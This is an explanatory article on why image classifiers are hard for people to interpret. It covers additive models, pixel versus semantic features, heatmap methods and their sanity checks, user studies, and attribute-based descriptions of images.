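# Raw pixel features versus semantic features: why the number and meaning of features limit human interpretation of image models

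## What it takes to read an image model

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "robin" or "traffic light". A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the classifier's rules by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of example pictures. Interpretability researchers study whether a person can understand how such a model gets from picture to score well enough to predict its output on new pictures and to notice when it gives the right answer for a bad reason.

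How well people can interpret a model depends largely on whether they know what its features mean and how many there are. A feature is any quantity that a model computes from its input and uses, such as the value of a single pixel or the output of a detector deep inside the model that responds to wings. Image models do badly on both counts, which is easier to see after looking at a model that does well on both.

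### A model that people can read

In the 1980s statisticians developed the generalized additive model, or additive model for short. Its prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the features, E[y] is the expected outcome, b0 is a constant, and g is a "link function" that puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual scale is log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. Each f can take almost any shape but depends on only one feature, so a person can draw it as a graph. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation for a software package that fits these models, describes each function as a lookup table. The model looks up a number for each feature, such as the patient's age, and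 adds the numbers up.

Researchers often cite an example about pneumonia. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana, now at Microsoft, trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The network was the project's most accurate model. But a friend who was training a rule-based system on the same data found that it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying, although the doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor.

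The pattern was real. Asthmatics noticed their symptoms early and usually went straight to intensive care, and Caruana said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that they had almost half the chance of dying that other patients had. An insurer could have used the pattern harmlessly to forecast costs, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that kept them alive. Caruana assumed that the network contained the same rule and thought he could remove it. He worried about what else the network contained that no rule-based system had exposed, so the team chose a less accurate model that doctors could inspect.

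Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of these patients. The model used 46 features, from age and blood pressure to laboratory tests, plus ten functions of pairs of features, so all of it can be shown in 56 graphs. Its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor) was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees, both of which are much harder to inspect.

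Reading the model takes only arithmetic. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If every other graph adds nothing, the total is roughly −0.85, which converts to a 30% chance of death.

The graphs contained the asthma rule, as expected. They also showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. The 1990s study had missed both. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that the data had no patients in that range, because whoever recorded the data had entered normal rates as zero. In the age graph, predicted risk jumped at 86 and dropped past 100. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for editing such graphs, reports the same age pattern in two black-box models of nearly equal accuracy,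 where it was harder to detect.

The model is also easy to repair. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor can delete the asthma graph without biasing the predictions. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) states that the graphs are not causal, but that they show exactly how the model makes its predictions.

Seven of the 46 features in the pneumonia data are chest X-ray findings, such as lung collapse or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Someone had already looked at the image and turned it into these few named facts, a step that an image classifier has to do itself.

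### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2017, Stanford lecture slides). The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A later version of the course, Stanford CS231n (2025), gives an example using a picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is higher, at 437.9, so the classifier labels the picture "dog".

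This is an additive model with the same form as the pneumonia model, and its graphs are straight lines. A reader can see every weight but has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with a weight of −0.5 on the second pixel, whereas a doctor could disagree with the asthma graph.

Deep networks put many layers of computation between the pixels and that final sum. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a map of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. This map is called a channel, or unit. Early units respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later units combine the earlier maps to respond to more complex ones.

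ResNet-50 is a convenient example. It belongs to a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2016). *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) describes how the network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and passes it through a first layer of 64 filters and then four stages of further layers. Along the way, the maps that the filters produce shrink from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7, while the number of filters rises. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) describes the last steps. The network averages each of the 2,048 final maps into a single number, and the resulting list is called the pooled feature vector. For each of 1,000 classes, a final linear layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to get a score. A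 function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

So the last step is additive again. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) treat a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer, hoping to read that layer like any other linear model. This is difficult because the layer has about two million weights, since every class uses all 2,048 features, and because no person chose those features. Training produced them because they helped the scores, and Weld and Bansal (2018) write in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that "we do not know what those hidden features denote".

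Newer models mostly keep the same overall plan but change the feature extractor. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six vision transformers, which divide a picture into about 200 patches and process them together. They trained a linear layer on top of each model to classify pictures. They expect current vision models to encode thousands of features. Their 377 participants had more trouble locating and describing the features of four recent general-purpose models than those of an older kind of model of the same size, so progress in capability has not made the features easier to read.

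### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation explains why a classifier labelled one photograph "quill". A global explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs, including how it recognizes quills in general. Weld and Bansal compare a local explanation to a doctor explaining one patient's diagnosis rather than teaching the patient all of medicine.

The graphs of an additive model provide both global and local explanations. The full set of curves is the global explanation, and the values read off them for one patient, sorted by size, are the local one. Deep networks are usually explained locally, with a heatmap that marks the regions of a picture that contributed most to the score. Lipton warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

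In the pneumonia case, someone who read local explanations for a hundred patients without asthma would have had no reason to suspect the asthma rule. A global reading would have revealed it, but that kind of reading places stricter requirements on the features. *CHiQPM* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed for readability, states that perfect global interpretability requires that people can understand every individual feature.

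### Meaning and number are separate conditions

Lipton distinguishes several meanings of transparency, and two matter most here. Decomposability requires that each part of the model (each input, weight and calculation) have an intuitive explanation. Simulatability requires that a person be able to take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The time limit matters for large neural networks. Caruana said in his interview that with all the weights he could simulate one "painfully, slowly", but also that you are "never going to wrap your head around ten million or a hundred million weights".

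Contrary to a common belief, Lipton concludes that linearity alone does not make a model readable. A linear model loses simulatability when it has too many features, and decomposability when its features are heavily engineered. Two imaginary bird classifiers, both simple sums, show how different these failures are.

Suppose a classifier uses only five features and scores "cardinal" as 2.1z1 − 0.7z2 + 0.4z3 + 1.8z4 − 1.2z5, where each z is a weighted mixture of all the pixel values. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, produces such mixtures. The score is easy to calculate from the five values, but nobody can look at a photograph and guess z4, or say whether the classifier relies on the bird or on the branch it sits on. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) surveyed the literature and found four papers that define interpretable features by contrast with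 principal components and the internal features of neural networks.

Now suppose a classifier uses 10,000 perfectly named features, such as "red crest", "hooked beak" and "snow on the branch". A person can understand any single weight, but at ten seconds per weight, reading all the weights for one class takes about 28 hours. If the model also uses pairs of features, there are about 50 million possible pairs to consider.

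The larger model can still be intelligible by a different test. Weld and Bansal ask whether a person can predict how the output changes when one feature changes. They point out that a linear model of text with thousands of words passes this test, since each word's weight shows what would happen if the word were missing. A model with 10,000 named features is therefore useful to people who have a specific question, but much less useful to people who don't yet know what to ask, as was the case with the chest-pain and heart-rate discoveries.

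A real model comes close to the second case. In the same study as the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features such as test results, drugs given and earlier visits. The fitted model had 4,456 terms. The researchers presented three patients instead of examining the whole model, and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. They reported that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient. The total features, meaning all those the model can use, were too many for a reader to examine, but the features per decision were perhaps still manageable.

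### The argument to be tested

These pieces fit together into an argument about image models:

1. Pixels have no meaning one by one, so a model that works directly on pixels is unreadable however simple its form.
2. The features that deep networks compute from pixels number in the thousands, and people often cannot tell what they stand for.
3. A person can make use of only a few features at a time.
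4. Therefore, reading an image model requires a small set of semantic features, meaning features that people can state, agree on and use to predict when the feature will respond.

Weld and Bansal come closest to stating the full argument. They recommend additive models where there is a moderate number of semantic features, and say that such models don't work for readers who are confused by the terms or overwhelmed by their number. For images, they expected people to have to make do with simplified explanations of inscrutable models, and they acknowledged that any simplification loses some faithfulness, the match between the explanation and what the model computes. This is a problem for the conclusion even if every premise holds, because readers' need for a small set of semantic features is not evidence that such a set exists or that it would account for most of what the model does.

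In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat sparsity, the use of few features, as usually part of interpretability for tabular data. They generally do not for natural images, and they ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For images, they prefer networks that compare a picture with known cases, or that separate different kinds of information internally, and that give visual explanations. They also deny that interpretable models must be less accurate, for images as well as tables. The abstract of Caruana (2024), *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*, makes a narrower claim about accuracy, limited to tabular data, where the features come with names.

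Rudin and colleagues write that each pixel is "not useful on its own". Lipton argues that the features deep networks use are at least "intuitively meaningful", because these networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model needs engineered features to perform as well. They can both be right. A pixel value has a clear definition, the amount of red, green or blue at one spot, but it has no steady connection to the thing in the picture. The same value at the same spot can belong to a cardinal, a fire engine or a sunset.

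## Pixels as features, and what heatmaps add

A standard model, such as a decision tree, takes a list of numbers as input, so programmers usually unroll a picture's grid into one long list with a feature for every pixel value. *Machine Learning and Images*, from the university course notes for CSE 163, shows this for a three-by-three grid. To tell dogs from cats, a programmer would rather have features such as "FloppyEars", but it is unclear how to write code that computes them from pixels.

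A three-by-three grid is enough to show the problem with pixel features. Suppose it contains a bright vertical bar on a dark background, with pixel values of 10, 200 and 10 in each row. An additive model could score "vertical bar" by adding the three values in the middle column and subtracting half of each of the other six, which gives 600 − 30 = 570.

| Picture | Rows | Values that change | Score |
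|---|---|---|---|
| Bar in the middle | 10, 200, 10 (three times) | none | 570 |
| Same bar, one cell to the right | 10, 10, 200 (three times) | 6 of 9 | −285 |
| Same bar, half the light | 5, 100, 5 (three times) | 9 of 9 | 285 |
| Two dots with a gap between them | 10, 255, 10; 10, 10, 10; 10, 255, 10 | 3 of 9 | 490 |

The first three pictures show the same bar, yet their scores range from 570 to −285, and the two dots score higher than the dimmed bar. In a photograph, where no background is perfectly even, moving the object by one pixel changes nearly every value. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways to visualise neural networks, argues more generally that a pixel's meaning depends on other pixels and changes with brightness and contrast.

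### 150,528 graphs

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so an additive model needs that many functions for each class. Viewing the graphs for one class at one per second would take about 42 hours.

Even a person who did this, and understood every graph perfectly, would learn nothing about shape. Take two neighbouring cells, each either bright or dark, and a model that should give a high score to an edge, meaning one bright cell next to one dark cell. The two pictures with an edge have a combined score of

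[f1(bright) + f2(dark)] + [f1(dark) + f2(bright)]

and the two pictures without an edge have a combined score of

[f1(bright) + f2(bright)] + [f1(dark) + f2(dark)].

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the model can't score both edge pictures above both even pictures, whatever f1 and f2 are.

Scrambling the pixels of every training picture in the same way doesn't change how well an additive model fits the pictures, and its graphs stay the same except for their labels. But a person can no longer recognise anything in the pictures, because shape depends on the relations between pixels, and the graphs contain none of these relations.

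The pneumonia model overcame a similar limit by adding functions of pairs of features, and a function of two pixel values can detect an edge between the pixels. But 150,528 values form about 11.3 billion pairs, which would take about 360 years to view at one per second. A beak also involves far more than two pixels.

### How to compute a heatmap

A heatmap explains a deep network's score for one picture without changing the network. It shows how much each pixel or patch contributed to the score, and there are several ways to calculate these contributions.

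To make a gradient heatmap, the program runs the photograph through the network and takes the score S for one class. It then works backwards through the layers, using the same calculation as training, to find how fast S changes with each input value. This gives 150,528 rates, written ∂S/∂x. To get one number per pixel, the program typically drops the signs and keeps the largest of the three colours' rates.

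For the bar model, the rates are 1 for the middle cells and −0.5 for the others. They are the same for every picture, including one with no bar, because the gradient of a weighted sum is its weights. A deep network's rates vary between pictures, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. If the score has levelled off, a small change to any pixel may barely affect it, even when removing the whole object would change it substantially.

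Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, deals with this by fading the picture in from a blank one, usually black. It averages each value's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far the value has moved:

contribution of value i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂S/∂x_i on the way from b to x

Here x is the picture and b is the blank. The contributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the blank's. For the bar, each of the three middle cells contributes 200 and each of the other six contributes −5, for a total of 570.

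An occlusion heatmap needs no gradients. The program runs the network once on the whole picture, then covers each patch in turn with a neutral colour and records how far the score drops. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches 16 pixels wide, so a map takes 197 runs. The size of the drop depends partly on the colour used. Painting over the bar with the background value of 10 lowers the score by 570, and painting it black lowers it by 600. A photograph with a blank square in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may cause some of the drop.

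Grad-CAM starts from the network's final feature maps, which in ResNet-50 are 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph. Each of the 49 cells then covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

LIME changes the features from pixels to superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. It divides the photograph into perhaps 50 superpixels and makes many copies with random ones greyed out. It then runs the network on each copy and fits a small linear model that predicts the network's score based on which superpixels are visible. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* explains that the linear model only has to match the network close to the input being explained.

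Superpixels give the reader fewer features, and each one can be more meaningful than a pixel. Fifty weights are few enough to read, and a superpixel can contain a whole beak. But a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so nobody can graph its effect across all pictures, as Caruana and colleagues could for a patient's age. LIME's explanations therefore stay local, each applying to a single picture.

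Researchers have not settled on the best unit or on how to compare units. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) builds heatmaps from irregular regions. Its user study compares four methods by showing people only the highlighted part of a photograph, with the same amount of area visible each time, and asking them to classify what they see. The test measures whether a region means something to people, not whether the network depends on it.

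### Where, but not what

The main objection to heatmaps is that they show where the network found evidence but not which property of that place affected the score. If a heatmap for a dog breed highlights the ears, the network might be using their pointed tips, their width at the base, the texture of the fur or the colour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that this is why heatmaps fail for classes that look alike, since the heatmap highlights the ears of both breeds.

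Heatmaps are also ambiguous outside photography. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps each heartbeat leaves on the trace. A cardiologist can't tell from the heatmap whether the network used the wave's height, its shape, or the time between it and an earlier part of the beat.

A Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't show which features contributed to the score, because the method adds up the contributions of 2,048 units at each of the 49 positions. If a beak detector contributes 3 and a feather detector contributes 1, the cell shows 4, just as it would if the contributions were swapped. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore proposes attributing the score to units as well as positions, so that a reader could see, for example, that a "floppy ear" detector mattered. This requires people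 to be able to name the units, and a layer has hundreds of them.

A heatmap shows where in an image the network responds, so the viewer has to infer what it responds to. Someone who sees a highlighted beak will probably conclude that the network recognises beaks, even if it is responding to a faint texture there that people can't see.

### Random weights and expert outlines

Before asking what a heatmap means, we should check that it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing learned was left. They ran similar tests on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. A heatmap that explains the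 trained network should lose its structure as the weights are replaced.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when researchers randomized the network's weights, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked the same however much of the network they randomized. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting maps by Grad-CAM's.

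The signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several steps. The outline probably remained because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random noise still looks like the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones, yet their Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits. An edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model, also produced pictures that looked much like some of the heatmaps. Judging a heatmap by whether it looks sensible is clearly unreliable.

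A weakness of the randomisation test is that its result depends on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out a common similarity score because Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer with built-in heatmaps, the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. By that measure the heatmaps fail. But only 10.9% of the most highlighted tenth of patches stayed the same, against 10% expected by chance, so almost all the highlights had moved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

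Other tests compare heatmaps with outlines that people have drawn around the relevant part of a picture. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five heatmap methods to 11 models on three sets of pictures. If the outline contained K pixels, they measured the share of the K most highlighted pixels that fell inside it. A heatmap with randomly shuffled pixels would score roughly the share of the picture that the outline covers.

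| Pictures | Share of picture inside the outline | Range of heatmap scores | Range of classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18% | 20% to 38% | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 30% | 29% to 46% | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9% to 3.3% | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Most of these scores are not far above chance, even for classifiers that make almost no mistakes, and bigger models did not reliably score higher. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven methods did poorly against human experts, although Grad-CAM did best. The heatmaps may be wrong, or they may correctly show that the classifier uses something outside the outline, which is what Cedro and Chlebus suggest for the collapsed lungs. An overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations, because using it to judge heatmaps means assuming that a good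 classifier relies on the same regions as a doctor.

Heatmaps can also change when a network is retrained. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so two equally accurate networks can rely on different ones. In *Signal or noise?*, heatmaps from networks that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.52. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found more consistent heatmaps for networks that predict people's judgments of an image's authenticity, at least among networks of the same design. The study still concludes that these networks predict the judgments well without identifying the cues people use to make them.

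### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

The most relevant evidence comes from studies that give people heatmaps and test whether they can predict what the model will do. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 online participants. Many of the pictures showed similar bird species, and the main versions hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

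When people saw one bird prediction with its Grad-CAM heatmap, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In a harder task, they saw heatmaps for four possible classes and had to pick the right class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is when users most need help from the heatmaps.

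Kim and colleagues also had people pick the class the model had predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of bird photographs, people succeeded 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. On ImageNet photographs, the rates were 48.0% and 35.6%.

The result for BagNet is more damaging because BagNet's heatmaps show the model's actual calculation. The network adds up evidence for each class from small regions of the picture and predicts the class with the highest total. To find the predicted class, participants only had to pick which of four heatmaps contained the most evidence. On birds, they picked correctly 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps apparently looked too similar for people to add up the evidence by eye, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap can leave people unable to predict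 the model's output reliably.

These participants were not bird experts, and each study had only 50. Kim and colleagues also compared their results with random guessing rather than with a group that saw no explanation.

Colin, Fel and colleagues did include such a group. They recruited 1,150 people and showed them pictures with the model's predictions, either with heatmaps or without. The participants then had to predict the model's output on new pictures, this time with no heatmap to help them. This is close to what "understanding a model" ought to mean, because people had to learn a rule and apply it. There were three tasks, each with two classes:

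- **Huskies and wolves.** The model used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. After the last of three training rounds, 84.1% of predictions by people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right, against 62.9% without heatmaps.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** The model had found differences that untrained people don't notice. Gradient heatmaps raised accuracy over the three rounds by about 13% relative to the group without heatmaps. Grad-CAM's improvement was not statistically significant.
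- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** The model made many mistakes on these two classes. None of the six heatmap methods helped, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse than those who saw none, though the differences could be chance.

Colin and colleagues looked for an explanation of the fox result. They found that heatmaps tended to help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked similar. Snow and grass look different, so knowing where to look is enough to tell them apart, but two foxes' faces look much the same. With only three tasks, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if the "where, but not what" objection is right. They also measured faithfulness by removing the most highlighted pixels and recording how far the score fell. This did not predict which heatmaps helped people, and if anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less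 useful. How complicated the heatmaps looked did not explain the results either.

Satisfaction surveys cannot replace tests like these. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether gradient heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. But people in HIVE trusted most of the wrong predictions, so a high trust rating is weak evidence that someone understands the model.

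### A mathematical limit

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, methods that are both "complete" and "linear" can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if the contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's contributions. This large family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method.

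Two models whose only feature is brightness show why. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the picture has brightness 1. As brightness increases, the first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at brightness 0.8 and then falls to 1. Any method whose contributions add up to the total change in score must therefore give brightness a contribution of 1 in both models. Yet slightly dimming the picture lowers the first model's score and raises the second's. Roughly speaking, the proof uses linearity to extend this ambiguity to models with many features.

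The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular network might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested this on image data and found results near chance. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because its values don't add up in this way. The gradient gives the right answer for very small changes to pixels, but people rarely want to know about changes that small.

### When location is the question

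Heatmaps are still useful when location alone shows what the network is relying on. Suppose one hospital stamps its name in the corner of its X-rays and treats sicker patients than other hospitals do. A network can learn to predict disease from the stamp. If a heatmap highlights that corner, a doctor doesn't need to ask which property of the tissue mattered, because there is no tissue there. The huskies and wolves were a similar case, and showed the largest benefit from heatmaps in the study by Colin and colleagues.

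A heatmap can suggest that a network relies on a feature for its answer, but it doesn't prove it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that can assign importance to features with no statistical connection to the answer, which it calls suppressors. A watermark can become a suppressor if it overlaps the part of the picture that matters. Suppose pixel A contains tissue plus watermark, and pixel B contains only watermark. A sensible network could compute A − B to recover the tissue. An unsigned gradient heatmap would then mark B as strongly as A, although the network uses B only to cancel out the watermark.

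When someone has a definite question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which is more direct. Here that means pasting the watermark onto clean X-rays and comparing the scores. The watermark raises A and B equally, so the score of A − B stays the same, whereas a network that treats the watermark as a sign of disease would give a higher score.

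## What makes a feature semantic, and what concepts leave out

### The semantic gap

In the 1990s, programmers building image search engines ran into the difference between pixel features and meaningful ones. Users wanted to find pictures of a crowded beach or a sad face, but the programs could compare only colours, textures and outlines. In 2000, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed this work in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* and traced most of its early disappointments to what they called the semantic gap, the mismatch between the information a program can extract from a picture and the meaning the picture has for a user in a given situation.

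A feature can be useful without being semantic. Most pictures with certain shades of blue in their upper part were taken outdoors, so a program can find outdoor pictures by checking for those shades, without a feature that represents sky, though it will also return a portrait taken in front of a blue wall.

Smeulders and colleagues expected a wide gap for a collection as varied as the internet and a smaller one for pictures that vary little, such as faces photographed from the front against a plain background. Chest X-rays are closer to the second kind, which is probably one reason the pneumonia data could include seven named X-ray findings.

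They doubted that words would close the gap, and called describing a picture in words "a daunting, probably impossible task". Labelling thousands of pictures is expensive, the labels are seldom complete, and some requests don't fit any label.

### Describing objects by attributes

In 2009, two groups tried to close part of the gap by using a fixed vocabulary of attributes, which later researchers often call concepts. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) define attributes as "properties observable in images that have human-designated names", such as "striped" or "four-legged".

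In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Farhadi, Endres and colleagues paid online workers to mark 64 attributes on roughly 12,000 objects of 20 kinds. Some attributes described shape ("is cylindrical"), some parts ("has wheel") and some materials ("is furry"). A program counted the colours, textures, edges and small local patterns in each object, which produced 9,751 numbers per object. The researchers trained a detector for each attribute on those numbers.

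The detectors could describe objects that fit none of the program's classes. A program whose only classes are horses and people can't label a centaur correctly, but its detectors can still identify legs, a torso and a face. When the researchers described 12 new kinds of object using only lists of attributes, the program matched 32.5% of the pictures to the right kind, compared with about 8% for guessing.

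Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, did the same for animals, using an older psychological table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 animals. The dataset has 30,475 pictures, according to the page where ISTA, an Austrian research institute, published it (*A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, 2009). In results that ISTA collected later, a method by Lampert recognised 44.1% of pictures of animals that were not in its training data, and the best of 13 methods recognised 68.3%.

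### From edges to scenes

Researchers often order visual features from "low-level" to "high-level". In a photograph of a bus, the lowest-level features are edges, where brightness changes sharply. Next come textures, which are patterns that repeat across a surface, such as brick or tarmac. Above those are parts, such as a wheel, then whole objects, such as the bus, and finally the scene, a city street.

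A feature's level of abstraction does not determine whether it has a clear meaning. "Vertical edge" is a clear description, though it reveals almost nothing about what is in the picture. The attributes that Farhadi and colleagues used come from several levels, since "furry" is a texture and "has wheel" is a part.

According to a widely held account, convolutional networks build more complex features layer by layer, from edges to wheels to cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. If it were right, the last layers would already contain semantic features, and the only obstacle to interpreting them would be how many there are.

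### Four tests that people run together

When researchers call a feature semantic, they may have any of four findings in mind:

1. **Naming.** People can put the feature into words.
2. **Agreement.** Different people, working separately, choose the same words.
3. **Prediction.** People can tell which new pictures the feature will respond to, and where.
4. **Use.** The model's output depends on the feature.

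The first three concern meaning and the fourth concerns faithfulness. A feature can pass some and fail others, as three awkward cases show.

| Feature | Naming | Agreement | Prediction | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A texture for which there is no word | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| A "dog" detector that responds only to dogs on grass | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| A snow detector to which every class gives a weight of zero | passes | passes | passes | fails |

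Suppose a unit responds to a kind of fine ridging that appears in corduroy, ploughed fields and some seashells. Ten people may describe the pattern in ten different ways, but after seeing twenty examples they can all pick out the next picture that will activate the unit. Farhadi and colleagues note that it is hard to describe the difference between cats and dogs, although the two look different in many ways. For someone who wants to anticipate a model's behaviour, predicting when a feature will respond matters more than having a word for it, so limiting features to a fixed vocabulary would discard a usable one.

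The dog detector is more dangerous because its label looks correct. If most dogs in a photo collection stand on grass, the pictures that activate the unit most strongly will all contain dogs, so people will label it "dog" and expect it to respond to a dog on a sofa. Only pictures that separate dogs from grass, such as dogs indoors and empty lawns, reveal the mistake.

Farhadi and colleagues found this with wheels. In their training pictures, wheels and metal usually appeared together (a correlation of 0.71), so a detector trained to find wheels could learn to find metal. In a second set of pictures, which included wooden carriages, the true correlation was only 0.17, but the outputs of the "wheel" and "metallic" detectors still had a correlation of 0.56. The researchers reduced this to 0.28 by choosing, for each type of vehicle, input features that could tell examples with visible wheels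 from those without. Five years later, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman wrote in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* (2014) that attribute detectors were still prone to learning properties that merely accompany the right one.

It is easy to overestimate how much people agree about attributes. Pairs of online workers gave the same answer to 84.1% of Farhadi and colleagues' attribute questions, but they would have agreed 82% of the time if each had said "yes" at random to one question in ten. Yes-or-no questions also hide differences of degree, as Parikh and colleagues point out. A short-haired dog is furry to some people and not to others. Later researchers measured agreement on the units of networks.

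The snow detector passes every test that involves only people and pictures, even though it has no effect on the model's score. Discovering this requires looking at the weights, or changing the feature and checking whether the score changes.

### What a description in concepts costs

The claim that people must give up detail to get meaning has several premises, and some are firmer than others.

Pixels describe a picture completely, but they lose information about the world it shows. Smeulders and colleagues call this the sensory gap, because two different solid objects can produce identical photographs, and no later processing can determine which one was there. Looking at an additive model on pixels is enough to see that pixels are unreadable.

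Describing an image by concepts leaves out much of its information. A 224 by 224 colour image takes about 1.2 million bits to store, while the answers to 64 yes-or-no questions take 64. Those answers could still be more than enough to pick one of 20 classes, which takes fewer than five bits, if the questions distinguish the classes.

Farhadi and colleagues gave a simple classifier the attributes that people had marked, so there were no detector errors, and it still told the 20 classes apart only 74% of the time. A better classifier might have done somewhat better, but a cat and a dog could be marked the same on all 64 attributes, and then no classifier could tell them apart. Researchers have since tried to measure completeness, which is how much a set of concepts accounts for.

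To make up for the missing information, the researchers added 1,000 "discriminative attributes". To make each one, they split a few randomly chosen classes or attributes into two sides, such as cats and dogs, and trained a detector to tell the sides apart by texture or colour. These features have no names. A classifier given the predicted attributes then scored 59.4% on the original 20 classes, against 58.5% when given the 9,751 numbers directly. This 2009 result already shows the trade-off, because the added features were neither few nor meaningful.

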